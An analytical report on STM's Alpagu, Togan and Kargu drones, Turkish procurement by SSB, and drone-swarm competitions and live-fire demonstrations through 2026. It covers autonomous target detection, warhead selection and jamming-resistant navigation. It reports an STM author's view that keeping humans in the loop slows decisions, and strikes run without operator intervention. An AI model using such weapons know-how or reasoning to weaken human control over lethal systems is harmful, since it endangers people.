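# STM's Alpagu and Togan drones and Türkiye's development of drone swarms

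## The Turkish defence agency, STM and the swarm programmes

Alpagu and Togan are small military drones from STM, a defence company in Ankara. Alpagu is a fixed-wing loitering munition and Togan is a multi-rotor reconnaissance aircraft. STM also makes Kargu, a quadcopter with a warhead, and has planned since at least 2019 to fly all three types in groups. Several other Turkish firms also have swarm projects. The state's defence procurement agency, SSB, started some of this work, but its role in the rest is often unclear.

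A loitering munition is an expendable drone that carries a warhead and can search or wait over an area before diving into a target. Unlike an ordinary missile, which usually needs a target before launch, it can be launched first and find a target afterwards. The Turkish press mostly calls it a "kamikaze drone".

Nearly all public information about these aircraft comes from the firms that make them or the state that buys them, so the source of each claim matters.

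### SSB and STM

SSB (the Presidency of Defence Industries) buys equipment for the Turkish armed forces and other security services and develops the industry that supplies them. According to its annual report, *2023 Yılı Faaliyet Raporu* (2024), the agency dates from 1985, became an undersecretariat in 1989, came under the President in 2017 and took its present name in 2018.

The Defence Industry Executive Committee sits above SSB. The President chairs it, and the other members are a vice president, the ministers of finance, the interior, defence and industry, the chief of the general staff and the head of SSB. The committee decides what to procure, and SSB carries out those decisions by signing contracts, arranging for prototypes and paying advances. SSB can also found companies or take stakes in them. Most of the money is meant to come from the Defence Industry Support Fund, which by law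 is held at the central bank, outside the general budget.

SSB omits the Fund's spending from its annual report because the committee decisions behind that spending are marked "secret". It also omits the details of its advanced-technology projects. The agency had more than 850 projects under way in 2023, and outsiders can usually find out whether it paid for a particular drone only if someone chooses to disclose it.

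The same committee founded STM by decree in 1991 to provide project management, engineering and advice to SSB and the armed forces. STM began working on drones much later, and they are still not its main business. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *STM, TOGAN-Mini İHA'yı göreve hazırlıyor*, general manager Özgür Güleryüz called naval work the company's largest field and listed warships for Ukraine and Malaysia and support ships for Portugal.

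Güleryüz also said that SSB made STM responsible for raising the Turkish share of the work in the navy's Reis-class submarines. In that programme, SSB is the customer and STM the contractor. But STM also designs products before it has a buyer. It designed its own small submarine, the STM 500, and in October 2026 it was still talking to the navy about turning the design into a project. So we can't assume that SSB asked for a drone just because STM makes it.

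### What makes a group of drones a swarm

In February 2019 STM published a research report on drone swarms, *Sürü İHA Sistemleri* (Kaderli, 2019), which described a swarm as a large number of drones that cooperate to carry out a particular task.

Cooperation is the important part of that definition. The drones in a swarm exchange data and divide tasks among themselves, so if one crashes, the others can take over its work. Five aircraft flying in a line along a stored route may look like a swarm from the ground, but each could be following its own list of coordinates with no knowledge of the others. If one of them crashed, the other four would fly on as before and its task would be left undone.

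Kaderli called self-organisation the most important feature of swarm technology, meaning that the group's behaviour arises from how its members interact with one another and their surroundings. Kalınbacak (2023), in the Turkish defence journal *Savunma Bilimleri Dergisi*, used almost the same words and gave the example of a route-planning method based on ant colonies. Ants leave scent on a good path, later ants follow the stronger scent, and a decent route emerges without any ant having planned it. Kaderli cited an American test with 103 small drones released in flight from an F-18. The testers told the drones what to do but not how to do it.

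The two broad ways to run a group of drones are central and distributed control. Under central control, as Kaderli explained it, the drones do not communicate with each other. An operator receives information from each one, coordinates them and assigns the tasks in advance. This is simpler to build and easier to optimise, but it copes badly with a fault in a drone or a break in the link. Under distributed control, each drone makes its own task decisions, so losing one does not stop the group. Every drone then has to be able to communicate, share information and make decisions, and the operator's role becomes more like a manager's.

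If three drones are each searching a field and one fails, an operator using central control has to notice and send another. Under distributed control, the remaining two detect the loss of contact and divide the third field between them. This requires more autonomy in every aircraft and much more communication between them. Kaderli also mentioned that a robot that cannot reliably predict what the others will do may end up competing with them.

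STM's phrase "man in the loop" means that a human operator controls target detection and attack. A swarm could have both distributed control and a man in the loop if the drones divided up the search among themselves and then waited for a person to approve each strike. Kaderli distinguished this arrangement from two others. With a human "on the loop", the system can detect, track and engage predefined kinds of target under supervision, as air defence systems do. With the human "out of the loop", it can decide to engage by itself. Kaderli's example of the last is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars.

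In a report published by STM, Kaderli argued that a person in the loop adds delay and makes decisions less effective, so machines with more autonomy would eventually be more efficient. This was one author's forecast in a survey of the literature, and STM attached a disclaimer to it. STM's later publicity, by contrast, puts great weight on the man in the loop.

### The 2019 competition

In the same month SSB invited small companies to build swarms. SSB's *Sürü İHA Teknoloji Geliştirme ve Gösterim Projesi Yarışma Duyurusu* (2019) announced the Swarm UAV Technology Development and Demonstration Project, a competition in four phases:

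- Phase one: fixed-wing swarms find and destroy targets in the open.
- Phase two: rotary-wing swarms navigate indoors.
- Phase three: fixed-wing or rotary-wing swarms eliminate hostile drones.
- Phase four: aircraft and ground vehicles operate together as a swarm, outdoors and indoors.

SSB divided phase one into four stages of increasing difficulty. In the first, firms would fly aircraft in formation along a programmed route. In the second, the aircraft would carry out surveillance and hand tasks over to one another. In the third, they would carry out reconnaissance and destroy targets at close range. In the fourth, a carrier aircraft would release the swarm to find and destroy distant targets. SSB gave only titles for the last three stages and promised the details later.

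In that opening stage, each firm had to launch five aircraft by hand or catapult, no more than five seconds apart, and get them into formation before the first waypoint. The route was 9 km long with five waypoints. SSB would provide the coordinates two hours before the flight, and the firm would load them into the aircraft at the field. The aircraft had to hold formation on the way out, could return by any path, and had to land where they had started. SSB would then check the route flown, using data transferred on a memory device. A firm passed if all five aircraft followed the waypoints and returned to the launch point.

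This stage barely counts as a swarm under the definition above. The pass criterion doesn't require the aircraft to exchange data or divide up a task, and a competent team could probably have met it with five well-timed autopilots. SSB itself labelled the stage a programmed formation flight. The next stage, in which aircraft hand over tasks, requires swarm behaviour in the strict sense.

The sums were small too. SSB allowed six months for development and offered each firm at most 30,000 lira (a little under 6,000 US dollars at the time) towards its costs, which worked out at 6,000 lira for each of the five aircraft. A firm that passed would get a 25% bonus of up to 7,500 lira and a contract for the next stage. There was no penalty for failing, and firms that failed would keep the money.

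Only micro, small and medium-sized firms could enter, which excluded STM and the other big defence companies. In a September 2020 statement carried by Haber.aero, İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, said the aim was to build smaller companies' ability in the field and widen the range of Turkish suppliers. He added that Turkish tactical drones were already doing important work as swarms, but gave no details. People often use "swarm" for several drones in the air at once, so his remark is weak evidence of true swarming.

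Demir said in the statement that using unmanned systems as a swarm considerably improves the protection of friendly forces, firepower, precise strikes and reconnaissance. Kaderli had written nearly the same sentence in STM's report a year and a half earlier, in a passage about an American programme. SSB's staff may have read the report, or both may have drawn on an older document. Either way, the agency and the company were describing swarms in the same terms, even though STM could not take part in the competition.

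According to the September 2020 statement, 26 firms applied. SSB supported those that met its requirements, and "many" of them flew at the Kalecik drone test centre. SSB did not say how many passed. Only stage one of phase one was over, and the successful firms were to go on to stage two. C4Defence's English version of the statement said that the "first phase" was complete, which would mean that small Turkish firms had already shown swarms finding and destroying targets, but the rest of the text rules this out.

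By then nineteen months had passed since the announcement, although only six had been allowed for development. The length of any delay is unclear because SSB had published the announcement with the application deadline still blank.

MilSOFT, a Turkish defence software company, was one of the firms that passed. According to a separate report on Haber.aero, it had spent three or four years developing swarm software with its own money, so SSB's 30,000 lira was small by comparison. It had flown five drones in the field and up to 25 in simulation, and was aiming for a working swarm of 50. The drones could fly in formation, change formation in three dimensions during a mission, and communicate with each other up to 500 metres apart. MilSOFT expected to be ready for reconnaissance within six months and for finding and destroying targets within a year, which would have completed the next two stages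 of SSB's plan.

Whether it kept to that timetable is unknown. SSB said in a September 2020 statement that stage two of the competition would follow, but it is unclear whether stage two took place or whether phases two to four ever opened. SSB may have run them quietly, merged them into other projects or let them lapse.

### Swarms and strike drones from the larger companies

The bigger firms did their swarm work elsewhere. The clearest case of SSB starting a project is Albatros-S, a 7.2-metre unmanned boat from ASELSAN, Türkiye's large defence electronics company. Yaylali (2021) wrote in *IDEF 2021*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, that SSB's division for innovative systems had started the project and that the development was privately funded. ASELSAN said that the boats could navigate and work together without central command, sharing sensor data to help one another avoid obstacles.

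In its own account, which Haber.aero (2022) carried in June of that year, SSB also said that it began the project and that ASELSAN ran it with smaller firms as subcontractors, but it did not say who paid. After a trial with four Albatros-S boats, the partners added a larger type, MİR, which ASELSAN was building with the Sefine shipyard. Demir said that boats of different types could now join the swarm or leave it. This is an advance on travelling in formation, because the swarm has to reorganise itself each time a boat joins or leaves.

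In the project's third stage the number of boats rose to eight. CNN Türk's *8'li İDA sürüsü göreve hazır* reported Demir's announcement that the boats shared out subtasks and split into sub-swarms, smaller groups that can each handle a separate task. The uses Demir listed included search and rescue and engaging suspicious vessels. In 2021 Yaylali had understood the boat to be unarmed, with no plans to arm it, but in October 2023 an Albatros-S with an explosive charge rammed and destroyed a target off Mersin.

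HAVELSAN, an Ankara company best known for military software, has made the most detailed claims about aerial swarms. According to TurDef, its general manager said the swarm work began with a research project in 2020. In one test at Kalecik, HAVELSAN operated two BAHA aircraft, two BARKAN ground vehicles and five drones together, which divided the tasks according to their abilities. SSB had planned something similar for phase four of its competition, but the only connections between the two are the test site and the idea.

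On 30 January 2026 HAVELSAN (2026) announced a field demonstration of a swarm of Poyraz quadcopters and said it worked without a central decision maker. Army Recognition's *Türkiye Deploys Autonomous POYRAZ Drone Swarm as Havelsan Demonstrates Live Kamikaze Attacks* gives a fuller account, in which the quadcopters split into sub-swarms and each group made a synchronised dive on its own target. A separate aircraft, BULUT, supplied live pictures. Faulty drones dropped out by themselves and the others carried on.

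HAVELSAN was right to test the drones by interrupting their communications during the flight. But the company simulated the interruptions itself, and Army Recognition cautioned that the demonstration could not establish how resilient the drones would be against real electronic warfare, which would depend on the conditions. The headline's "deploys" is also too strong, because this was a demonstration. According to HAVELSAN, the approach and the engagement sequence ran without operator intervention, and preset mission rules limited when the munitions could activate. Such rules are a weaker safeguard than having a person approve each attack.

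Senior civilian and military officials watched the demonstration, but the published accounts do not identify any of them as SSB staff. HAVELSAN did not name SSB as a customer or source of funding, so the accounts support no SSB role beyond possible attendance.

Much less is public about the swarm being developed by Baykar, the private company that makes the Bayraktar TB2, Türkiye's best-known armed drone. The OECD's *Baykar Tests Autonomous Swarm Kamikaze Drones*, an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records a test in which ten K2 drones made autonomous swarm and formation flights. The K2 is a long-range drone that carries a warhead and, according to the entry, can operate without satellite navigation. An AI system wrote the entry, which is short and does not indicate how much of the flying was swarm behaviour and how much was formation, or whether SSB ordered the K2, paid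 for it or was involved in the test.

STM has not presented either of its newer drones described below as part of a swarm. It launched Kuzgun and several other products at the 2026 SAHA defence fair. Güleryüz told Anadolu Ajansı that Kuzgun has a range of more than 1,000 km and can carry a serious warhead, but did not say who had ordered or funded it. STM may have designed it without an order, as with the STM 500 submarine.

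Alkan has gone further and entered service. It is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the operator steers using live video from its camera. STM first showed it under the name Kargu FPV. On 23 November 2026, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli kamikaze FPV "STM ALKAN" Türk güvenlik güçlerinin envanterine girdi*, STM announced the first deliveries to Turkish security forces after acceptance tests. The company gives the range as 10 km and the top speed as 140 km/h. Alkan uses the same warheads and fuzes as Kargu. The operator marks a target, and the drone makes the final dive by itself. It can also be controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which makes it immune to radio jamming.

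STM did not say how many it had delivered or to which service, and it did not mention SSB. The agency's job is to buy equipment for these forces, so a contract through SSB seems likely, but neither STM nor SSB has confirmed one.

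## Alpagu and Togan: what they are and who has them

STM first showed Alpagu and Togan in 2017, together with Kargu. Turkish forces received their first Togans in 2022, and STM announced in 2025 that Alpagu had entered service with Turkish forces.

### How Alpagu works

The Alpagu system consists of an aircraft, a launcher and a ground control station, and one soldier can carry it. EDR Magazine, in *Killer drones from Turkey*, described the version STM took to a fair in Bogotá in December 2017. Its square launch tube pushed the aircraft out with air pressure. The wings and tail opened after launch, and an electric motor drove a rear propeller.

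STM says on its product page *ALPAGU* that the aircraft navigates by itself, with a man in the loop for the attack. The operator works from a rugged touchscreen and uses the aircraft's daylight and infrared cameras. In *ALPAGU Ready for Duty in the Field* (2025), STM adds that a soldier can set up and launch the system within a minute, and that the aircraft can abort its mission or destroy itself. A single-use aircraft needs a function like this in case it finds no suitable target.

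STM lists Alpagu at 1,950 g, with a wingspan of 883 mm and a 270 g warhead. It cruises at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), stays up for 15 minutes and can fly up to 8 km from the ground station.

At that speed and in still air, Alpagu takes 6 minutes 40 seconds to fly 8 km, which leaves 8 minutes 20 seconds to loiter, search for a target and attack it. A headwind of 5 metres per second would lengthen the outward flight to almost nine minutes and cut the remaining time to about six. The warhead is about 14% of the aircraft's weight, if STM's figure for the weight includes it.

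Alpagu could cover 18 km in 15 minutes, so the 8 km limit comes from the radio link, not the battery. STM gives the 8 km as a line-of-sight distance, so a hill or tall building between the aircraft and the ground station could shorten it. STM also advertises strikes on targets "outside the line of sight". The two claims are compatible because a soldier who cannot see a target behind a ridge may still have a clear radio path to an aircraft flying above it.

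On paper, Kargu flies longer and farther than Alpagu, with more than 30 minutes in the air and a range of 10 km. STM promotes Alpagu for its light weight, dive speed and small radar signature. The weight is easy to compare with that of other drones, but STM publishes no figures for the dive speed or radar signature. STM also says that only two comparable systems are in production worldwide, but it doesn't name them or explain what makes them comparable.

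STM says one ground station can control several Alpagus at once through a mesh network, in which each aircraft can relay data for the others. This could be central control, since STM does not say that the aircraft divide up the work themselves. In a January 2026 announcement about Kargu and Alpagu, STM listed swarm operations as an ability of Kargu but not of Alpagu.

### From the first showing to Turkish service

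STM announced the names Alpagu, Kargu and Togan on social media in spring 2017, ahead of the Turkish defence fair IDEF. It gave no details, and C4Defence's *IDEF Surprise by STM* (2017) assumed all three were for air defence. By December STM was showing a model called Alpagu 2 in Bogotá. The whole system weighed 3.7 kg, according to Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017).

In April 2018, Davut Yılmaz, then STM's general manager, presented another version, Alpagu Block II. Daily Sabah reported in *Local kamikaze drones see high foreign demand* (2018) that STM would probably export its kamikaze drones for the first time that year. Alpagu's first export came in 2023.

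The best-documented test took place on 17 June 2021 at the Aksaray firing range. STM said that Alpagu flew for about ten minutes with a live warhead, followed its target using image-tracking software and hit it precisely. Shephard Media reported in *Alpagu kamikaze UAV hits the target* that the target was stationary and that SSB's video showed the aircraft exploding one or two metres above it. That height fits the proximity fuze that STM lists for Alpagu, which sets off the warhead near the target without contact.

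The test is good evidence that the aircraft could fly, track a fixed object and detonate. It provides little evidence for STM's claim that Alpagu can also strike moving targets. It provides even less for STM's statement that the target could not detect Alpagu until the last moment, since a stationary object on a firing range probably had no means of detecting it.

STM said after the test that it aimed to hand Alpagu to the Turkish armed forces "very soon", but a foreign customer came first. *STM Awarded Contract for Export ALPAGU Fixed Wing Loitering Munition System* (MilitaryLeak, 2023) reported the first export contract in November 2023. The customer's name is not public. *STM Completes ALPAGU Loitering Munitions' Domestic Delivery* (Azman) dates delivery of the first batch to late 2023, only weeks after the announcement, so STM had probably built the aircraft already.

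On 24 October 2025, more than four years after the Aksaray test, STM announced that Alpagu had passed its acceptance tests and entered Türkiye's inventory. The first foreign buyer had ordered the drone before Turkish forces took it into service. STM presents that export as a success, and commercially it was one. The company has not explained the delay in Türkiye. The cause could have been technical, or the forces may have felt less need for Alpagu because they already had Kargu, which entered service in 2018.

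It is also unclear whether the Turkish order is finished. In the October 2025 announcement, STM said it had completed domestic deliveries, but in the same text general manager Özgür Güleryüz said deliveries were continuing. He may have meant STM's drones in general or a further batch of Alpagu.

### The European contract

The second known export is to Europe. In *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe*, dated 16 January 2026, STM announced contracts to supply Kargu and Alpagu to one of the 23 countries that belong to both NATO and the European Union, but did not say which. Yaylali, in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, reported the deal for Janes after STM confirmed it, but could not name the country either. STM called this the first European export of both weapons, so Alpagu's 2023 customer must be outside Europe.

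STM is to mount Kargu and Alpagu on armoured vehicles and connect them to battle management software, which commanders use to follow a fight and direct their units. STM usually advertises the drones as weapons that a soldier carries on foot. Güleryüz said that STM hoped to fit its drones to more of the customer's vehicles if the project went well. In January 2026 this was still a plan, and the announcement gave no quantities, contract value or delivery dates.

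STM said at the same time that its drones were in service in 15 countries on four continents. By November 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı, Güleryüz was saying that STM had exported drones to more than 15 countries. These totals cover all of STM's drones. Binnie's *African country places first export order for STM Boyga mortar-armed quadcopter* reported in July 2024 that Kargu alone had gone to more than ten countries, so Kargu probably accounts for most of the total. There is public evidence of two foreign customers for Alpagu.

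### What STM has not disclosed about Alpagu

Azman noted that STM did not disclose how many Alpagus it had delivered to Turkish forces. STM has also not published a price or a number for export customers.

There is little evidence that Alpagu has been used in combat. In the January 2026 announcement, STM said that Kargu and Alpagu had both performed strongly in the field with Turkish security forces. It had announced Alpagu's entry into service less than three months earlier. When STM gave details, it said that various forces had used Kargu in counter-terrorism, special operations and cross-border missions, but it said only that Alpagu was designed for such work.

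In February 2026, Militarnyi spoke to a company representative and reported in *Turkish STM Unveils Bomber Drone and Fiber-Optic Reconnaissance UAV* that STM's drones had seen real combat. This claim again covered the whole range. STM labels Togan "Combat Proven" on its product page, but does not do so for Alpagu. Turkish forces may have used Alpagu in combat, but none of these statements gives a date, place or operation.

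### Alpagu-B

In May 2026 STM launched Alpagu-B at the SAHA fair. Defence Blog, in *Turkey’s STM debuts new AI-guided kamikaze drone*, described it as a larger, longer-range development of Alpagu. It weighs about ten times as much as Alpagu, and its warhead is about fifteen times as heavy.

STM's web page *ALPAGU-B* and its brochure *ALPAGU B* give different figures for the Alpagu-B. The table compares them. Its last two rows are calculations that assume still air.

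| | Alpagu | Alpagu-B (web page) | Alpagu-B (brochure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.95 kg | under 20 kg | 20 kg |
| Warhead | 270 g | 4 kg | 4 kg |
| Control distance, line of sight | 8 km | 40 km | 40 km |
| Endurance | 15 min | 30 min | 40 min |
| Cruise speed | 20 m/s | "25 m/h" | 108 km/h (30 m/s) |
| Height above ground | 80–200 m | under 500 m | 50–1,000 m |
| Time to fly the full distance | 6 min 40 s | 26 min 40 s, at 25 m/s | 22 min 13 s |
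| Time left on arrival | 8 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s | 17 min 47 s |

The web page's "25 m/h" must be a misprint, most likely for 25 metres per second. Even with that corrected, the web page and brochure figures differ widely. On the web figures, Alpagu-B would have barely three minutes to find a target after flying 40 km, making it closer to a slow missile than to a loitering munition at that range. On the brochure figures, it would have almost 18 minutes. STM may have updated only one of the documents, or the two sets of figures may describe different configurations. Until STM clarifies this, the 40 km is best read as the range of the radio link. STM names no buyer in either document.

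Alpagut, a third weapon with a confusingly similar name, is larger still. STM developed it with the Turkish missile maker Roketsan. Azman reports that it has an 11 kg warhead and a range of more than 60 km, and that it has been tested from Akıncı, a large armed drone.

### Togan is a scout, not a munition

Togan is neither a fixed-wing munition nor a swarm attack system, though some lists of autonomous weapons describe it as one or the other. For example, Artificial Weapons' *STM Togan*, an anonymous and undated web entry, classes it as a "swarm system" still in testing, whose drones coordinate the timing of their attacks without an operator routing each one.

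STM, however, describes Togan on its product page, *TOGAN*, as a multi-rotor aircraft for surveillance and reconnaissance that takes off vertically. STM lists a stabilised set of daylight and infrared cameras as its payload, and no warhead. The entry also wrongly places Togan in testing; Turkish forces have had it since 2022.

Readers could easily mistake Togan for an armed drone because STM launched it alongside two loitering munitions and has since flown it in mixed swarms with Kargu.

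Togan is unarmed but can still support an attack. Its software can pick out and follow a moving object, and the system can calculate the target's coordinates and share them. In 2022, Al Defaiya's *Turkish Security Forces Receive First “STM TOGAN” Mini Surveillance UAVs* reported that shared ground-station software would let Togan pass this information in real time to Kargu, Alpagu and Boyga, a quadcopter that drops a mortar bomb. STM now lists only Kargu as a partner for Togan. It may have dropped the other two links or just shortened the list.

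STM also offers Togan for correcting artillery fire. An observer uses its cameras to see where a shell lands and tells the gunners how far it missed, so they can adjust their aim. Soldiers have long done this from high ground with binoculars.

Togan suits this work because it can stay in the air for 45 minutes, three times as long as Alpagu. Its stated range is 10 km with an external antenna and 6.5 km with the ground station's built-in antenna. At 20 metres per second, flying 10 km out and back takes about 17 minutes, which leaves about 28 minutes over the area. According to Al Defaiya, when one Togan's battery runs low, a second can automatically take over the mission in the air. This is a modest form of swarm behaviour, since it involves only two aircraft and one kind of task.

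Protection against jamming shortens Togan's flight. STM says the drone can resist jamming of satellite navigation with a special antenna, and can fly without satellite signals using a system called KERKES. The brochure *TOGAN* lists both as optional versions. The standard aircraft flies for 45 minutes, the antenna version for 35 and the KERKES version for 30. STM advertises the 45-minute flight and flight without satellite signals together, but they belong to different versions. With KERKES, the same 10 km trip would leave about 13 minutes for observation.

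Togan can also work from NEST, an automated 400 kg hangar that houses one drone and recharges it in 35 minutes. STM says Togan can carry out missions from NEST without human intervention. In September 2026, Anadolu Ajansı reported field tests of Togan with NEST to monitor important sites, in *STM’nin otonom sistemleri sahada gücünü gösterdi*. It also reported tests of Togan with equipment for signals intelligence, which means collecting information from radio and other transmissions. The agency called the tests successful but gave no measurements.

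### Togan's users and the smaller Togan-M

İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, announced the first Togan deliveries in August 2022. Daily Sabah's headline, *Turkish army receives 1st domestic multi-rotor mini UAV* (2022), named the army as the recipient, but Demir referred to the "security forces", which can also include the gendarmerie and police. He also said "we developed" Togan. This ties SSB more closely to Togan than to some of STM's other products, but it does not show whether the agency ordered the design or bought an existing one.

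Binnie cited Güleryüz as saying that STM had exported Togan to two African countries by July 2024. Neither the countries' names nor the number of aircraft is public. In October 2026 Güleryüz told Anadolu Ajansı that the military was using Togan very actively. His statement and the "Combat Proven" label make it more likely that Togan has been used in operations than that Alpagu has, but both claims come from STM and neither identifies an operation.

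STM launched a smaller model, Togan-M (also called Togan-Mini), at SAHA in May 2026. The product page *TOGAN M* lists the quadcopter's weight as 2,350 g, about a third of Togan's. Togan-M flies for 30 minutes at 15 metres per second and has a radio range of 6.5 km. It carries daylight and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder.

If Togan-M loses its radio link, it switches to the mobile phone network. In *New Strategic Move in Mini Reconnaissance* (2026), STM calls the range over that network unlimited, but coverage and battery life still limit it. The company also advertises an architecture "closed to internet" to protect data, but does not explain how that works alongside the mobile connection.

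STM wants to sell Togan-M to civilians as well as soldiers. Güleryüz told Anadolu Ajansı that it could compete with civilian drones on price, but he did not give the price. He also said that someone who had never flown a drone could learn to use it in a few hours. He expected it to be ready for series production within a few months and to be in the field in 2027. STM's early forecasts for Alpagu were wrong by years, but Togan-M should be easier to bring into service because it is an unarmed quadcopter and needs no warhead or fuze tests.

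## STM's swarm tests, 2023 to 2026

STM published five swarm demonstrations between 2023 and October 2026, and Kargu was the attacking drone in all of them. The first two used six drones each, and the last three used 20, with live warheads. The demonstrations are decent evidence that one operator can send 20 Kargu against several targets at once, but poor evidence of how the swarm would perform under jamming or enemy fire.

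### How the swarm works

STM chose distributed control, so the loss of one drone should not stop the others. But STM says on its web page *Swarm Technologies* that such a swarm can lose members only "up to a certain limit", which it does not specify.

After take-off, the drones fly to the area autonomously in formation. STM lists seven formations, including a line, a V and a circle. The formation spreads out the cameras for the search and lines the drones up for the dive. Separate software keeps them from colliding.

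Over the area, each drone runs object-detection software on its own camera images. When one finds a possible target, it shares the information with all the others and the system alerts the operator, who no longer has to watch a separate video feed from every drone. But an operator who relies on the alerts may never notice a target that the software has missed. STM also doesn't explain how the swarm determines whether two drones have found the same vehicle or different ones, which it must do to divide the work sensibly.

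The swarm then ranks the targets and divides into sub-swarms. STM says it can divide the swarm using either fixed rules or AI, and that it is still improving its methods. Fixed rules are easier to test because they always give the same answer for the same inputs. STM has not said which method it used in any of the demonstrations.

Kargu can carry an anti-personnel or an armour-piercing warhead. According to STM's *Swarm Intelligence UAV Project*, the swarm also picks a drone with the right warhead for the target, whether a person or a vehicle. If it misclassified the target, it would send the wrong weapon.

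The aim is what STM calls a saturation attack, in which more drones arrive at once than the defenders can handle. The company says drones can join or leave the swarm in flight, sub-swarms can reunite, and the operator can change the mission partway through.

### KERKES and navigation without satellites

Satellite navigation signals are weak, so a jammer can drown them out and a false signal can lead a drone off course. As with Togan, STM offers two remedies, KERKES and an antenna that reduces reception from the direction of the jammer.

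KERKES combines camera images with readings from motion sensors. If the operator has loaded an up-to-date map made from aerial photographs, KERKES can work out the drone's coordinates. STM's *GNSS-Independent Navigation* explains that without a map, KERKES gives only the drone's speed and its position relative to the take-off point. Small errors then tend to add up, so the estimate usually gets worse as the flight goes on.

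SSB's role in KERKES is clearer than in most of STM's drone work. In *GNSS-Independent Operation Capability for UAV’s* (2025), STM says it developed the system under SSB's auspices, signed the contract in August 2019 and delivered it in 2022. Shephard Media's *KERKES gives Turkey capability to operate drones in GPS-denied environment* also reported SSB's support and described KERKES as a way to control drone swarms amid jamming.

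Whether Kargu has KERKES is harder to establish, because STM has made three statements that don't fit together easily:

- In July 2025 general manager Özgür Güleryüz said that STM had fitted KERKES to Togan and was "now extending it to our strike UAVs".
- On its undated swarm project page, STM says that it has already integrated Kargu with KERKES and anti-jam technology.
- On its undated navigation page, STM says that such equipment often makes loitering munitions too expensive to be worthwhile.

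All three could be true if STM has made KERKES work on Kargu but doesn't expect customers to pay for it on every aircraft. A loitering munition destroys its navigation equipment when it attacks, while a scout drone brings it home. In its test announcements, STM lists KERKES among the swarm's capabilities but doesn't say whether the drones it tested carried it or flew without satellite signals.

The OECD's AI-written database entry *Turkey Deploys AI-Enabled Autonomous Strike Drones ALPAGU and KERKES System* describes Alpagu as navigating with KERKES, but in July 2025 STM named only Togan as having the system.

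KERKES also solves only half of the jamming problem, because the drones need radio to share information about targets, and an enemy can jam that too. STM describes the links between its drones as robust but publishes no figures for them.

### The five demonstrations

| Event | Kargu | Warheads | Targets | Observers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haydar Aliyev exercise, Kars, 2023 | 6 | Not stated | Not stated | None |
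| Video released 24 July 2025, place not stated | 6 | Three anti-personnel, three armour-piercing, probably not live | A mock vehicle and a group of personnel | None |
| Polatlı, announced 27 January 2026 | 20 | Live anti-personnel | Three | Head of SSB and two lieutenant generals |
| EFES-2026, Seferihisar, 20 May 2026 | 20 | Live anti-personnel | Number not stated | Defence minister, chief of the general staff |
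| Ateş Serbest-2026, Polatlı, reported 14 October 2026 | 20 | Live anti-personnel | "Enemy infantry", attacked in two groups of ten | Defence minister, chief of the general staff, land and air force commanders |

STM demonstrated BUMIN, its project to give Kargu drones swarm functions, at the 2023 exercise held jointly by the Turkish and Azerbaijani armed forces. STM took the name from an old Turkic word meaning "division" or "union". The company says the results met all expectations, but it describes the flight in one sentence, saying that six Kargu took off and carried out a swarm operation. This is too little detail to show whether the drones operated as a swarm or were only flown at the same time.

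Two years later, during the IDEF fair in Istanbul, STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargu fly in formation and detect a mock vehicle and a group of personnel. The three drones with anti-personnel warheads then dive at the personnel, and the three with armour-piercing warheads dive at the vehicle. The warheads were probably inert, because STM later called its Polatlı test the swarm's first with live explosions. STM doesn't say how many attempts it took to get this footage.

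The test at Polatlı, near Ankara, was a much larger step. On 27 January STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargu drones under one operator had flown to the target area by themselves, divided into sub-swarms for three targets and attacked simultaneously on a single command. STM didn't give the date of the test or the size of each sub-swarm.

Going from six drones to 20 makes coordination harder because any two drones can collide or choose the same task, and the number of possible pairs rises from 15 to 190. STM has stayed at 20 drones since then.

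At EFES-2026, a large exercise on the Aegean coast, the attack took place at night. STM (2026) says the swarm detected and classified its targets by itself and shared them before striking. In the dark, the drones presumably relied on their infrared cameras, although STM doesn't discuss this.

The October exercise, Ateş Serbest-2026, returned to the Polatlı range. Bulut Kartal (2026) reported STM's statement for Anadolu Ajansı in *STM'nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu*. In the scenario, the swarm took off after enemy infantry had been detected, though STM doesn't say who or what detected them. The drones did their own detection and classification on arrival, but they were not searching unknown ground.

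### What the tests leave open

STM reported direct hits in all three live-fire tests, but none of its announcements gives a hit rate, and the reports could be true even if some drones had crashed on the way. The company also doesn't say how many drones were lost, how many false detections there were or whether there was any jamming. Nor does it say whether the targets moved, how far apart they were or whether anything tried to stop the attack. If the drones faced no defence, the tests can show that they arrived together, but not that they would saturate one.

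STM must have much of this information. If every drone attacked, the three tests used up 60 Kargu, enough for a useful hit rate.

The published accounts also don't establish that control was distributed. If the operator had assigned each drone a target before take-off and all 20 had dived at a preset signal, the test would have looked much the same to the observers. A better test would be to remove a few drones during the flight and see whether the others took over their tasks.

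Neither the English nor the Turkish version of STM's announcement of the Polatlı test mentions a particular drone failing or another drone replacing it. The English version says the swarm kept the mission going "even when certain elements became inoperative during the operation", which seems to describe actual failures. But the Turkish version, *Türkiye'de Bir İlk* (2026), says only that the system showed the resilience to continue if some elements were to drop out. The Turkish reads like a description of the design, and the English looks like a loose translation of it. HAVELSAN, by contrast, said that it deliberately interrupted communications during its own swarm demonstration.

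The trade press noticed some of these gaps. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* judged the Polatlı swarm consistent with a leaderless design, but noted that STM had not disclosed how much of its behaviour was programmed in advance. STM also had not said whether the drones reassign tasks without the operator, or what limits apply if they lose contact with the ground. TurDef expected them to continue with their last instructions in that case, because systems of this kind usually do.

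Army Recognition wrote in *STM Executes Türkiye’s First Live-Fire Drone Swarm Using 20 KARGU Loitering Munitions* (2026) that STM still had to demonstrate repeatability, scale and robustness under heavier electronic warfare. STM has since made some progress on repeatability. It repeated the attack twice within nine months, in front of the defence minister, which companies don't usually risk with an unreliable system, though it may have had failed rehearsals that it never announced. STM has published nothing since January that shows further progress on scale or electronic warfare.

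The live-fire tests also did not cover warhead selection, one of the swarm's main functions, because every drone carried an anti-personnel warhead. The 2025 video is the only published example of that selection.

### Alpagu and mixed swarms

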